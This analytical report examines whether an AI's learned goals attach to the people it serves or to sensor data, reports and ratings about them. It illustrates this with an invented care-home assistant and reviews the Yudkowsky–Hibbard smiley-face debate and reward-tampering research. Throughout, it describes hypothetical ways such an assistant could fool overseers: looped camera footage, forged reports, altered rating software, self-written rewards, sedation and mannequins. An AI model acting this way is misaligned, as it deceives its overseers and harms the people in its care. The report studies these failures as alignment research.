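# Whether an AI's Values Attach to People or to Its Evidence About People

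## What a value pointer is and what it can attach to

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Many of those goals mention people, such as keeping patients healthy, doing what a customer wants, or looking after residents. An AI with such a goal needs an internal stand-in for these people, because it receives only data about them. The *value pointer* is the part of the AI's goal that picks out whose welfare or wishes the AI is to serve. Designers mean it to pick out the people themselves, but it can pick out the data instead, or a smile or a written report. An AI with a misplaced pointer may still do excellent work as long as it can get the data only by helping the people. Once it can get the data some other way, nothing in its goal favours helping them.

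More ambitious instructions do not remove the difficulty. Perhaps the most ambitious is the proposal in the alignment theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that an AI act on what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, insofar as their wishes would then agree. The wishes that count are those of currently existing humans, according to *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on alignment.

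Such a procedure still needs information about the person. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Extrapolation corrects this mistake using knowledge about Fred, which might be a complete readout of his brain state or only an approximate model of his mind. If the model describes something other than Fred, the procedure will extrapolate that instead. Yudkowsky jokes that one could give the name "volition-extrapolating dynamic" to a process that imagines Fred replaced with a potted plant and decodes the waving of the leaves.

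He also wants the first version of the procedure to be able to rewrite itself, so that the programmers' errors need not be permanent. This helps with many errors but does little if the pointer has picked out the wrong thing. The rewriting has to start from something ("One cannot bootstrap from a vacuum," he writes), and it is guided by the extrapolated wishes of whatever the pointer has picked out. If that is the plant, the revised procedure will still be guided by the plant.

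Who belongs among the people is a further, moral question. The 2004 essay starts from the billions now alive and leaves them to decide whether to include chimpanzees. It also raises the concern that the extrapolated wishes of infants and people with Alzheimer's disease might not be complex enough to include being rescued. Settling who belongs would give the designers a correct list of names, but each name could still connect to the wrong thing.

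### A care home

In an invented example, a care home installs an AI assistant to keep its residents well and content. The assistant controls the heating, proposes changes to medication, draws up the nurses' rounds and manages the video feeds on the duty nurse's screen. It gets its information from cameras in the bedrooms and day room and from the nurses' written reports. It learns from a rating between one and five that the manager enters every evening. One of the residents, Mrs Aldous, has a bad hip.

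On a bad day her hip hurts, and she grimaces and groans. A camera turns the light and sound into a file. The duty nurse, who is watching the feed from the office, writes that Mrs Aldous has been uncomfortable since lunch. The manager reads this in the evening and enters a two. The causal chain therefore runs:

resident's condition → face and voice → camera file → report → rating

Only the last three items reach the assistant. Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* contains a chain of the same form, for a machine that must learn to put a strawberry on a pedestal: there is a strawberry, and a person sees it, classifies it, and presses a button that labels the scene a success. The rating corresponds to the finger in that title, and Mrs Aldous is what it points at.

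To predict anything along this chain, the assistant needs a *world model*, an internal account of what exists and what causes what. Much of that account will concern things that no sensor registers, such as Mrs Aldous's pain, which the assistant has to infer from her grimace, her report and the painkiller she took at noon. A quantity that a model infers from observations but never observes directly is a *latent variable*.

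*The Pointers Problem*, an essay on how values connect to the world, treats ordinary things like trees, rocks and cars as latent variables for human beings too, because only light reaches the eye. It also argues that even a perfect reasoner could not deduce the position of every atom in a tree from a video feed. Its main claim is that people mostly care about latent variables, and specifically about their true values. For example, people want others, including those they will never meet, to actually be happy, not just to look happy to them.

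The *proximal causes* of an observation are near the sensor, such as the light on the lens or a monitor that someone has placed in front of the camera. The *distal causes* are farther away, such as Mrs Aldous in her chair and, farther back still, the hip that makes her grimace.

A short note called *the pointers problem* describes the relation between model and world as a function that maps a chair in the model to a chair in the world. The assistant's world model must likewise contain something that corresponds to Mrs Aldous's pain. For some concepts this is impossible. *The Pointers Problem* gives the case of someone who values the happiness of ghosts, which presumably corresponds to nothing in the world. Care-home residents are an easier case because they exist, but the designers also need the goal to use the variable for the pain. A world model that has this variable will also have variables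 for the camera file, the report and the rating, and the value pointer can attach to any of them.

Which variable the goal uses affects how the assistant compares plans, even though the assistant only ever consults its own model. Suppose one plan is to play a recording of a comfortable afternoon into the camera feed. The world model predicts that the recording will change the file and leave the hip as it was. The plan does nothing for a goal that depends on the hip, but it fully achieves a goal that depends on the file and takes less effort than treating a hip.

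### Three substitutes for a person

Here, *evidence* means anything the AI receives that normally indicates a person or a person's condition. It can be sensor data, reports or outward signs, and a value pointer can attach to any of these.

The first thing a value pointer can attach to is sensor data. In *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, Yudkowsky (2016) imagines someone who wants an AI to cure cancer and shows it healthy patients so that it can learn what success looks like. The AI receives a pattern of pixels from a webcam. The designers want it to acquire the goal of there being patients like these, but the demonstration also fits the goal of there being pixels like these. In his worked example, which uses strawberries, an AI that learns the pixel goal might achieve it by putting a picture in front of its own webcam. (Yudkowsky calls the strawberry a "proximal" cause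 of the image, but it is a distal cause on the definitions above.) The equivalent in the care home is looping last Tuesday's footage of Mrs Aldous dozing. How to make an AI form goals about the causes of its data was an open problem when he wrote, and he proposed a way to test a solution but did not offer one.

Reports can mislead an AI even when nobody lies. In *The Pointers Problem*, an AI tries to learn what people want by showing them pictures of possible worlds, some with mass killings under way, and asking them to rank the worlds. People rank a world low when they notice mass graves, but they notice them mostly in pictures of news broadcasts and miss the killings that nobody has covered. The AI therefore learns that people prefer worlds where mass killings stay out of the news. A summary of the essay, *the pointers problem distilled*, concludes more generally that an AI which relies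 solely on human feedback will treat suffering as acceptable when the human cannot see it. The care-home assistant could cause a similar problem by scheduling the nurses' rounds for hours when residents seldom fall, because fewer falls would then be reported even though every report was true.

Outward signs include a grimace, a groan, a smile and relaxed hands. The person is really in the chair, but may not be in the condition that the sign normally indicates. A smiling face can be a rictus grin, as *The Pointers Problem* notes, which is one problem with using smiling faces as a training signal. In a care home, heavy sedation can give Mrs Aldous a calm face and a quiet voice whether or not she is well, and the camera file would still be genuine. Behaviour can also mislead when there is no person at all. In his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky considers an AI built to pay attention to social entities,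 and expects it to fill the solar system with tiny interacting agents pushing billiard balls around.

The rating at the end of the chain inherits all of these weaknesses and has some of its own. Arbital's *Environmental goals* takes the case of an agent that is supposed to put an apricot on a plate and that receives a video feed plus a reward signal whenever a human observer, seeing an apricot there, presses a button. The entry lists four ways for the signal to come apart from the apricot, and each has a counterpart in the care home:

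| With the apricot | With the residents |
|---|---|
| The AI makes cheap fakes that fool the observer | The assistant shows the nurse old footage, and the manager rates in good faith |
| The AI gains control of the physical button | The assistant enters the ratings itself |
| The AI changes how a button press registers with it | The assistant alters the software so that a two arrives as a five |
| The AI gains control of the reward channel | The assistant writes fives straight into its own input |

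The designers intended doing the job to be the only effective way to get the signal. That may well be true while the assistant is weak, and then learning to get high ratings amounts to learning to look after residents. Arbital argues that it stops being true as an agent gains abilities, since each new ability may give the agent another way to get the signal.

### Mistaken belief and misdirected goal

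Suppose a first-aid class leaves a mannequin under a blanket in an armchair in the day room. The assistant turns up the heating near the armchair and counts one more contented resident. The assistant's world model may mistakenly represent the mannequin as a person. Or the world model may represent it correctly, and the mannequin still counts toward the assistant's goal. The evening's log would look the same in either case.

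People make mistakes of the first sort all the time. Farah and Heberlein (2015), in *Neuroethics Personhood*, argue that the human brain has an innate system that attributes personhood automatically whenever a humanlike face, a humanlike body or responsive behaviour triggers it. A nurse who glances into the day room may well say good afternoon to the mannequin. She stops when she gets close enough to see what it is, because she wanted to greet a resident. (Farah and Heberlein go further and claim that personhood corresponds to no real category of objects in the world. If they are right, it is bad news for anyone who hopes to attach a pointer to persons in general. A care home could still attach one to the residents on its list.)

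A misdirected goal persists even when the agent learns more about its environment. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) formalizes a thought experiment by Ring and Orseau that shows this. An agent can pass its observations through a "delusion box", which alters them so that the agent receives the greatest possible reward. The agent assigns probability *P* to the box's existence. If the box exists, using it brings a constant reward of 1, so using it is worth at least *P*. If the agent leaves the box alone, it gets an average reward *r*, below 1, if the box exists, and at most 1 if it does not. Leaving it alone is therefore worth at most *rP* + (1 − *P*), so using the box is better whenever *P* is greater than 1/(2 − *r*). For an agent that would otherwise average 0.8, the threshold is about 0.83, and the agent can bring *P* as close to 1 as it likes by exploring its environment.

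So the agent chooses the delusion because it has learned that the box exists. We can roughly tell the two failures apart by whether better information corrects the error, as it did with the nurse, or causes it, as it does here. But the argument is about an idealised agent whose goal is stipulated to be observed reward. It leaves open whether training would give the care-home assistant such a goal.

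*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) classes the delusion box as tampering with the input to the reward function, the part of the system that computes the agent's reward from what it receives. One of the paper's examples is that people build increasingly realistic virtual reality partly to "fool" their own reward functions into registering more interesting circumstances than the real ones. Someone wearing a headset knows that the dragon they see isn't in the living room but enjoys it anyway. The comparison is loose because most people also want things that no headset supplies.

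Often the human has a false belief and the AI does not. In Arbital's strawberry case, the AI makes a realistic plastic strawberry, and the person with the button thinks it is real. The AI knows it is plastic. Likewise, when the assistant loops last Tuesday's footage, the duty nurse is wrong about Mrs Aldous and the assistant is right. From here on, this report is about misdirected goals of this kind, and it discusses mistaken beliefs only where they could be confused with such goals.

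Cleverness alone would not let an assistant avoid this problem. A clever assistant would probably know that footage is not a person and that the manager had the residents in mind. But this knowledge is part of its world model, and it affects what the assistant does only through its goal. If the goal is for the camera file to show a comfortable woman, then understanding the difference between Mrs Aldous and her recording mainly helps the assistant choose the recording over her.

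Adding an instruction to serve the residents *in the sense the manager intends* is not enough either. If that instruction gets into the goal through training, it does so through examples and ratings. What the manager intends is itself a latent variable. The assistant's evidence for it is what the manager writes and how the manager rates, and a pointer to the manager's intentions can attach to that evidence, just as a pointer to Mrs Aldous can attach to the evidence about her. The goal may also take shape early in training, when the assistant understands little, and the assistant would then use its later, better understanding to pursue the goal it already has. A clever assistant is likely to have a world model with a variable for how Mrs Aldous really is, which makes part of the designers' work easier, but they still have to make the goal depend on that variable.

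## Listing the rival goals: the smiley-face examples

Training on the manager's evening rating will give the care-home assistant some goal, and the designers' first task is to list every goal that could result. This is hard because the intended goal tends to look like the only one. Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Bill Hibbard argued about an example of this problem on and off from 2003. They never agreed, but their argument provides many entries for that list.

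### Hibbard's proposal and the mannequins

Hibbard, who worked at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, published his proposal in 2001. *Re: Two draft papers* (Yudkowsky, 2006) quotes the central passage. Hibbard wanted to give intelligent machines emotions, above all an unconditional love for all humans, rather than constrain them with laws. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more intelligent machines as an innate value, so that human happiness would reinforce the machines' behaviour and unhappiness would discourage it. The more intelligent machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness, much as investors' software learns to predict prices, and would use the predictions as values too.

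The procedure relies on reinforcement learning, in which a system comes to favour whatever behaviour has brought it reward. Researchers have since used smiles as a source of reward. *Affect-based Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration and Learning* (2019) presents a reward function trained on spontaneous smiles, although its purpose is to help a machine explore, not to make people happier.

Hibbard's *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003) quotes and answers an objection that Yudkowsky had sent the day before. Yudkowsky wrote that a drug he called "euphoride" and "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would each satisfy a goal defined on faces, voices and body language. The AI would seem to work as long as it lacked the physical means to replace people with mannequins, or expected to lose if it tried.

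Hibbard thought this described a stupid machine. He defined intelligence as a simulation model of the world that predicts how behaviour will affect values in the long run, as opposed to a tight loop from stimulus to response. An intelligent mind, he argued, would build a model that equates human happiness with a loving family life, food and shelter, freedom, friends and a meaningful vocation, and unhappiness with things like loneliness, hunger and drug addiction. He compared it to a baby. Babies love their mothers because of simple values about touch, warmth, milk, smiles and sounds, and as they learn, those values become connected to a rich set of values about the mother herself. Hibbard also said that he valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but that his model of the world never led him to consider drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

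This reply fits a cruder AI than the one Yudkowsky described. Hibbard is right that a machine that grabs at the nearest smile lacks foresight, but Yudkowsky's machine has foresight and waits until it can win. Its model may contain everything on Hibbard's list, including the fact that mannequins have no friends and no vocation. Hibbard needs to show that learning all this moves the machine's value from the face to the person behind it, and his only evidence for this is the baby and his marriage. He also complained that the same objection would apply to any grounded definition of value, meaning one tied to something the machine can observe. It probably does, but that doesn't support those definitions.

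### Who votes on who is human

Three years later Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter that used the 2001 proposal as an example of failure. The example now involved smiley faces instead of mannequins, and he asked whether an AI with such values and enough power would tile the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of them. Hibbard (2006), in the same *Two draft papers* exchange, made three complaints. First, the chapter illustrated the danger with a failed Army neural network, a kind of system he had never proposed using. Second, anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser of human expressions that outperforms people and would not be fooled by a smiley face. Third, he had changed his design in 2004.

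His public *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) makes the second complaint most sharply, accusing Yudkowsky of assuming an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet unable to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.

Yudkowsky answered that the AI "*is* the code", not something separate that could read the code, judge it silly and reject it, as he thought Hibbard was picturing. The smiley faces look stupid to the programmers because they are so far from what the programmers wanted. He also pointed out that a young AI cannot manufacture molecular smiley faces, so nobody has occasion to teach it that they do not count. Once it can make them, the programmers' frowns will not correct it, because the tiny smiles will outnumber the frowns.

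The 2004 design has two learning processes. The first learns to recognise humans and their happiness, and its reinforcement is agreement from the humans it currently recognises. The second learns how to behave, and its reinforcement is human happiness as the first process recognises it. Hibbard made the change because he thought a fixed recogniser would go out of date as the world changed, especially once it contained intelligent machines.

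In his second reply (2006), Yudkowsky changed the example so that the AI could make molecular speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" and count the chirping as agreement. Hibbard (2006) answered that people know what other people mean because they classify things in much the same way, and that they agree almost unanimously about what is a human. He wrote that a sufficiently intelligent mind will learn to classify as people do if agreement with humans reinforces its classifications.

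The problem lies in that condition, because reinforcement reaches the AI as observed agreement, and the AI must already have some way of deciding whose agreement to count. In Hibbard's design, the recognised humans in effect vote on who is human. This vote will tend to keep an initially correct recogniser correct, even as people change, but a recogniser that initially classes talking mannequins as human will count their votes too.

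The same weakness affects some safeguards that Hibbard offered in the exchange. He suggested averaging happiness across people, so that the AI has no motive simply to increase their number, and scoring the dead as maximally unhappy, so that it has no motive to kill the miserable. Suppose the care home has ten residents at two out of five, and the assistant's concept of a person also covers ninety mannequins with fixed smiles, which it scores at five. The average rises from 2 to 4.7, although the residents are no better off. The rule about the dead would at least protect them from being killed. Yudkowsky rudely dismissed all of this as rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*, but he was right that the safeguards assume the AI can correctly identify who is a person.

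### Telling two images apart and classifying a new one

Hibbard repeatedly insisted that a superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a human being. Yudkowsky agreed, and *Magical Categories* (2008) explains why he thought this beside the point. A computer can tell any two different images apart by comparing their bits. It needs more than that to classify a new image, because no part of the image shows which class it belongs to. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 bits, one for each pixel, and no additional bit that marks it as a good example of a smile.

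The essay gives an AI two small datasets. The first is for training and consists of three smiles, which the trainer labels positive, and four frowns, two cats, a boat and a car, which the trainer labels negative. The AI meets the second after it has become superintelligent. At least two concepts fit all eleven training labels, and they part company on the new images:

| New images | If the AI learned "smiling person" | If the AI learned "smile-shaped thing" |
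|---|---|---|
| One human smile | Positive | Positive |
| Two molecular smiley faces | Negative | Positive |
| Two frowns, two cats, two galaxies, two nanofactories | Negative | Negative |

Which column the AI follows depends on how it generalises. Which column is correct depends on what the trainer wanted, and the trainer's wishes enter the data only through the labels. (There is also a proof that perfectly correct labels can leave two goals tied.)

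Yudkowsky's 2006 message contains an earlier version of the datasets, in which all twelve negative examples were dogs, cats, boats and a car. "Human face" fits those labels just as well as "smile" does. The 2008 version includes frowns, which rule out "human face" but not molecular smiley faces. A negative example rules out only the rival goals it contradicts, and a trainer will seldom think to include one without first thinking of the rival.

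Yudkowsky supports this by counting the possible concepts. There are 2^65,536 possible images of that size, and each way of sorting them into positive and negative is a possible concept, so there are 2^(2^65,536) concepts. No collection of labelled photographs narrows these down to one, so the concept a learner arrives at depends almost entirely on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to generalise in some ways and not in others.

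The count is right, but it doesn't show which concepts a real learner favours. Critics have pointed out that neural networks generalise far better than the size of the space would suggest. Language models trained on chess games can now play chess, and the chess program Stockfish uses a neural network trained on board positions. The essay, however, mocks the idea of getting a chess player by running a neural network over winning and losing sequences of moves. So the enormous number of concepts does not make "smile-shaped thing" likely. But the labels alone cannot exclude it, and anyone relying on the learner's bias to do so should find out what that bias is, for instance by showing the trained classifier some smiley faces.

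The Army network that annoyed Hibbard comes from a story about camouflaged tanks. Researchers took a hundred photographs of tanks among trees and a hundred of trees alone. They trained a network on half of each set, and it classified the other half perfectly. When the Pentagon tested the network on its own photographs, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to distinguish the weather instead of detecting tanks.

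This story should not be cited as a finding, because Yudkowsky had come across several versions, had never found an original source, and said that it might or might not be fact. It still works as a thought experiment. The researchers in the story held back photographs for testing, as good practice requires, but the test could not reveal the weather problem because the reserved photographs shared it. In the 2006 exchange, Yudkowsky also pointed out that someone who wanted a weather detector could have used the same photographs and labels, and complained that the stupid network had learned to detect tanks.

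### "It's not that stupid"

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected in the comments on *Magical Categories*. He agreed that happy faces were too shallow a goal, but argued that intelligence requires the ability to form deep and reliable abstractions. A superintelligent machine would therefore have no trouble distinguishing smiling faces from happy people. It would not turn the world into happy faces by accident, he wrote, because "It's not that stupid," but it might still do so if that was its goal.

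Yudkowsky's first reply was that several deep abstractions fit any given example. An apple is a red thing, a product of evolution and an economic resource, and an AI that understands all three still has to use one of them to sort the next object. Likewise, a superintelligence will notice that the smile of someone with a badly burned face is unusual, but that does not settle whether it counts. His second reply was simpler and, I think, better on the facts of the case. Hibbard wanted smiling faces to reinforce the machine's behaviour, so a machine that never confuses smiling faces with happiness will keep pursuing smiling faces and will not drift toward happiness by mistake.

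Legg's objection rules out an AI that mistakes a smiley face for a person, but not one that knows the difference and has the wrong goal. Legg himself allowed that the machine might have happy faces as its goal.

Large language models have since made part of the dispute testable. The alignment researcher Alex Turner asked one about the molecular smiley face and reported that it answered correctly. Someone replied that any model trained to please human raters would give the right answer, whatever was going on inside it. Others objected that this assumes such models pursue ratings, which is also disputed. Turner's result counts against the essay's pessimism about teaching categories like "smile" by example, because a model evidently can learn the ordinary concept from ordinary text. It is much weaker evidence about what an AI would pursue if smiles had been its reward.

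In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Richard Loosemore suggests that programmers could include checking code that makes the AI consult them whenever its plans seem not to match their intentions. Yudkowsky had called a check of this kind an extremely good idea, but he worried that an AI whose preferences include the programmers' satisfaction might get more of it by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why an AI that must consult the programmers before acting would rewire their brains before consulting them. He has a point if the check is a rule about what the AI must do first. But if it is one more goal, measured by the programmers' approval, Yudkowsky's worry stands and approval belongs on the list of rival goals.

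### Replacing people, forcing smiles and drugging people

Writers on this subject often mention mannequins, wired faces and drugs together. Yudkowsky's 2003 objection pairs the mannequins with the drug euphoride. *Magical Categories* ends with an AI that would tear off your face, wire it into a permanent smile and start making copies. These examples are different failures with different remedies, and one can separate them by asking who has to exist for the AI to achieve its goal.

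An AI whose goal is to make mannequins or smile-shaped things, such as pictures of smiles, can fill the galaxy with them after the last person is gone. This is the only one of the three outcomes in which something else replaces people.

An AI that forces faces to smile does need people, or at least their faces. Its goal has found the right individuals and attached to the wrong thing about them. (The copying machine at the end of the essay goes further, and by then the AI has slipped back into replacing people.)

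In the drug cases, the people survive and may really be content. Loosemore quotes the psychologist Gary Marcus, who in 2012 imagined a computer programmed to maximise human pleasure that puts everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. A commenter on *Magical Categories* called the smiley faces wildly implausible and suggested that Yudkowsky should have used an AI that spikes the water supply with a drug that makes everyone profoundly content. Even without AI, people disagree about whether that sort of contentment is good for someone. A designer could attach a value pointer to the right residents and still get this question wrong.

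All three appear in Steven Byrnes's *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), which discusses a plan by the reinforcement-learning pioneers David Silver and Richard Sutton. Under that plan, a user who asks to get fitter might have an AI whose reward depends on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. Byrnes points out that the AI could strap the step counter to a paint shaker, which would not involve the user at all. It could also force the user to do cardio training forever, or drug the user to sleep.

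Silver has also spoken of an AI that understands people's distress and happiness signals and adjusts when it upsets them. This is close to what Hibbard proposed in 2001. Like Hibbard's 2004 design, Silver's plan has a second layer, in which user feedback adjusts the reward. Byrnes replies that a clever system for choosing among reward functions doesn't help if every available one leads to dangerous behaviour. He calls the set of options a "100-dimensional snake pit". His argument depends on every option being bad, and he supports this claim by finding a loophole in each example he tries.

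### Babies, mothers and dolls

Human babies, Hibbard's example, are the obvious case of learners that start with crude signals and mostly end up caring about people. Developmental psychologists have found that newborns turn toward simple face-like patterns more readily than toward scrambled ones, so a drawing can satisfy their starting preference. Yet children generally grow up to love their mothers and have no special devotion to drawings of faces. If the world model alone produces this change, then Hibbard was right and ordinary learning will attach an AI's values to people anyway.

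Turner, in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, gives some support to this view. He argues that the genome can't easily locate concepts in the brain, much as researchers struggle to locate the concept of a tree in a trained neural network. The concept of death, for instance, probably will not form at a predictable place, so the genome cannot specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes them frightening. Turner infers that the genome cannot hard-code many human values and biases. If this also holds for the concept of one's mother, then evolution was in roughly the position of Hibbard's engineers. It could wire up responses to warmth, milk and faces, but caring about the mother herself had to be learned.

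That would show that some combination of simple signals and learning can produce care for people, but not that every combination will, which Byrnes gives reasons to doubt. If you see Ahmed queuing for ice cream, you learn what he wants, what he believes and what happens to people who queue, but this doesn't make you want to join the queue unless you already like ice cream. Similarly, hunters and soldiers model the minds of those they are about to kill, and sociopaths can understand other people very well without caring what happens to them.

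Sociopaths are an awkward case for Hibbard because they have a rich model of other people but lack the values he expected to come with it. Byrnes concludes that most people (over 95 per cent, he says) have innate social drives that make kindness and fitting in feel rewarding in themselves. He thinks these drives are part of the brain's reward function and very different from anything Silver and Sutton suggest, and that nobody yet knows how they work. He guesses that the reward depends on what the brain is thinking and planning as well as on what happens outside it. A reward signal wired to a smile recogniser would not depend on the AI's thoughts or plans.

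Byrnes agrees with Hibbard that learned values can diverge from the reward that produced them. People refuse an addictive drug because they do not want to become addicts, even though their reward function would score the drug highly. Some addicts take medication that blunts the drug's reward. Hibbard was describing roughly this kind of divergence when he said that he would never drug his wife. This is both good and bad for the designer, because a learner's values can diverge from its reward in ways the designer likes or dislikes.

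Human attachment also stays closer to the original cues than Hibbard's example suggests. Children love dolls that they know to be dolls, and some adults become attached to companion chatbots, programs built to converse like a friend. Farah and Heberlein's claim that people automatically attribute personhood to things with humanlike faces and responses would help explain this. But a child with a favourite doll does not usually want to exchange her mother for more dolls, so these attachments seem mostly to exist alongside care for people. Human values also formed where a smiling face nearly always belonged to a person and nobody could mass-produce people or smiles. An AI's training may resemble those conditions much more than its later operation does.

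### What goes wrong if you reward an AI for making you smile?

Turner has posed a thought experiment to other alignment researchers. You train a huge neural network that acts in the real world, and you watch it through a webcam that it doesn't know about at first. You press a reward button whenever its activities make you smile. With a suitable curriculum, the network eventually becomes generally intelligent. Turner asks what happens next.

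One stock answer is that the AI kills you and presses the button for ever. Another is that it paralyses your face into a smile. Turner regards the second as a substantial and poorly supported claim about what training puts into an AI. He expects training to produce a range of tendencies that particular situations trigger, such as telling a joke when a person is near. He was 80 per cent confident that it is very hard to train an AI whose settled goals concern only familiar quantities, such as the number of happy people or the reward signal, and nothing peculiar, such as how often it has to look at a cube in a blue room. He did not find this reassuring. He was unsure what would happen but thought something would probably go wrong, and he suspected he could write plausible stories in which things end up bad but not horrible.

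One respondent thought Turner's spread of tendencies was too untidy, because training favours compact solutions and a general problem-solver with a few simple goals is more compact than a heap of special cases. Turner and others doubted this, arguing that a full search for the best plan in every situation wastes time, that humans don't work that way, and that the kind of simplicity neural networks favour may not be the kind the argument depends on. Nobody in the discussion had an experiment that settled the question.

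Another respondent argued from the order of events, in which something makes you smile, you smile, and then you press the button. The AI needs useful habits before its world model includes the button, so its first habits aim at things closer to its own actions. If those habits already earn, say, 90 per cent of the possible reward, a new rule aimed at the button adds little and may never replace them. On this account, the AI will most likely value something that comes before the smile, possibly something very strange. The respondent limited the claim mainly to less advanced systems, since a capable planner could work out that a new rule is better and adopt it. In the care home, the residents come before the camera in the causal chain, but so do the thermostat and the medicine trolley, so the AI could come to value any of them.

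An AI that has learned from human text, by contrast, has already read about reward buttons and about AIs told to make people smile. Some respondents thought it might therefore act on the button early, get rewarded and keep doing so. Turner answered that an AI can know about a reward without wanting it, just as he knows that his own brain has a reward system but does not primarily care about it.

One participant, who had often repeated such scenarios, explained that they were never forecasts. Nobody knows how to rule them out, so nobody can rule out something equally bad that is harder to imagine. That is also a good reason to list unlikely goals.

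### The care-home assistant's rival goals

The designers can list most of the rival goals by following the causal chain from Mrs Aldous's hip to the assistant's input and writing down a goal for each link. The drug cases add a goal about the residents' feelings, and the mannequins add one about anything that looks like a resident. Turner's question adds the assistant's own habits. An assistant with any of the goals in the table could have earned good ratings during a month in which it looked after people properly.

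| Goal that the rating could teach | A way to achieve it without good care | Does it need the residents? |
|---|---|---|
| The residents are well | None | Yes |
| The residents feel content | A drug that makes them content whatever their condition | Yes |
| The residents' faces and voices show comfort | Sedation that relaxes the face and leaves the illness untreated | Yes |
| Comfortable-looking figures occupy the rooms | Mannequins under blankets | No |
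| The camera files show comfortable residents | Last Tuesday's footage | No |
| The nurses' reports are good | Rounds timed to miss the falls, or forged reports | No |
| The manager believes that the residents are well | A persuasive and false account of the day | No |
| The manager enters a five | Flattery or pressure | No |
| A five arrives at the assistant's input | Altered software | No |
| The rooms are warm and the rounds frequent | Heating and visiting rooms that nobody lives in | No |

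The assistant might acquire several of these goals at once. It could care somewhat about the residents and somewhat about the reports, and behave well until a false report is much easier to arrange than a hip replacement. The list will also have gaps, since no designer will think of the cube in the blue room. If the assistant does something no row explains, such as warming the linen cupboard every night, the designers should work out what goal would explain it and add a row for it.

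## Checking whether the training data can separate a person from the evidence

Designers who have a list of rival goals can check it against the training data before training. For each day in the data, they work out the rating to expect under each goal and look for days on which the expected ratings differ. If the expected ratings for two goals never differ, the data are *ambiguous* between them, as Yudkowsky's smiley-face labels were, and the ratings do not favor either goal during training.

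Three of the care-home goals show how this works. Under the *resident goal*, a high rating means Mrs Aldous is well. Under the *camera goal*, it means the camera file shows a resident who is well. Under the *staff goal*, it means the staff would record that she is well.

| Day | Resident goal | Camera goal | Staff goal | Rating the manager enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is comfortable and the feed is genuine | High | High | High | High |
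| She is in pain and the feed is genuine | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| She is in pain, the feed is a loop, and a nurse looks in on her | Low | High | Low | Low |
| She is in pain, the feed is a loop, and nobody looks in | Low | High | High | High |

Even years of days like those in the top two rows would not separate any of these goals. A loop that a nurse discovers is evidence against the camera goal. Only the undiscovered loop separates the resident goal from the staff goal, but the manager's rating is wrong that day, so training on that rating favours the staff goal.

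### One looped day in a thousand

Suppose the resident goal and the camera goal start at odds of 1 to 4, perhaps because the camera file reaches the assistant directly and Mrs Aldous's condition does not. The data cover 1,000 ordinary days. On each day, the manager's actual rating has a probability of 0.99 under either goal, with the remaining 0.01 allowing for typing errors. Each day multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two probabilities, which is 0.99/0.99, or 1. The odds are therefore still 1 to 4 after 1,000 days, and adding more days like these would not change them.

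Then the manager deliberately loops last Tuesday's footage, walks to Mrs Aldous's room, finds her in pain and enters a low rating. That rating has a probability of 0.99 under the resident goal and 0.01 under the camera goal. The ratio is 99, so the odds become 99 to 4, or about 25 to 1, in favour of the resident goal. But the rating also has a probability of 0.99 under the staff goal, because the manager recorded what she found, so the odds between the staff goal and the resident goal stay where they started.

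A mistaken rating can undo the gain. Suppose Mrs Aldous goes quiet when the pain is at its worst, and an agency nurse who does not know this sees her quiet on a genuine feed and reports a good afternoon. Under the resident goal, this high rating has a probability of 0.01, and under each of its two rivals it has a probability of 0.99. One such day returns the odds between the resident and camera goals to 1 to 4. It also multiplies the odds of the staff goal over the resident goal by 99.

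### How many separating cases a network needs

This calculation assumes that the learner gives every day its exact weight, but neural networks can largely ignore rare cases. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows this with simulated mice in mazes. The mouse earned a reward for reaching the cheese, which was usually in the top left corner, so in most mazes it would take the same route whether its goal was the cheese or the corner. The researchers varied how often the cheese was somewhere else, from one in 100,000 mazes to one in ten.

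With ordinary training on randomly drawn mazes, the mouse kept heading for the corner until the share reached about 10 per cent. A task with keys and chests also needed about 10 per cent, while a maze where the cheese was usually on a dish needed about 1 per cent. One looped day among 1,001 is about 0.1 per cent.

They also prove a theorem that explains why rare cases have so little effect. Training seldom finds the best possible policy and usually stops at one that scores nearly as well. If scores run from 0 to 1 and any policy within 0.01 of the best is good enough, then a policy can fail completely on any set of cases that makes up less than 1 per cent of the data and still be good enough. If looped days were that rare, an assistant could get every one of them wrong.

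Their remedy is to find the neglected cases with an adversary, a second process that chooses the training mazes. It favours mazes with the highest *regret*, the gap between the best achievable score and the score the mouse gets. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is out of the corner, so the adversary supplies more of those mazes. In theory, a policy that keeps its worst-case regret small cannot end up pursuing the corner instead of the cheese. In the experiments, every version of the method worked in the corner maze at a share of 1 per cent. The strongest version, which was given the best achievable score for each maze, worked in all three tasks at every non-zero share they tried. A version that used an estimate of the best score did worse than ordinary training in the task with keys.

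The method assumes that the reward is reliable in the unusual cases. This is reasonable in the cheese maze, because the program that runs the maze tracks where the cheese is. In the care home, the manager gives the score. If nobody discovers a loop, the assistant gets a five and its measured regret is zero, so the adversary has no reason to choose that day.

### The vault

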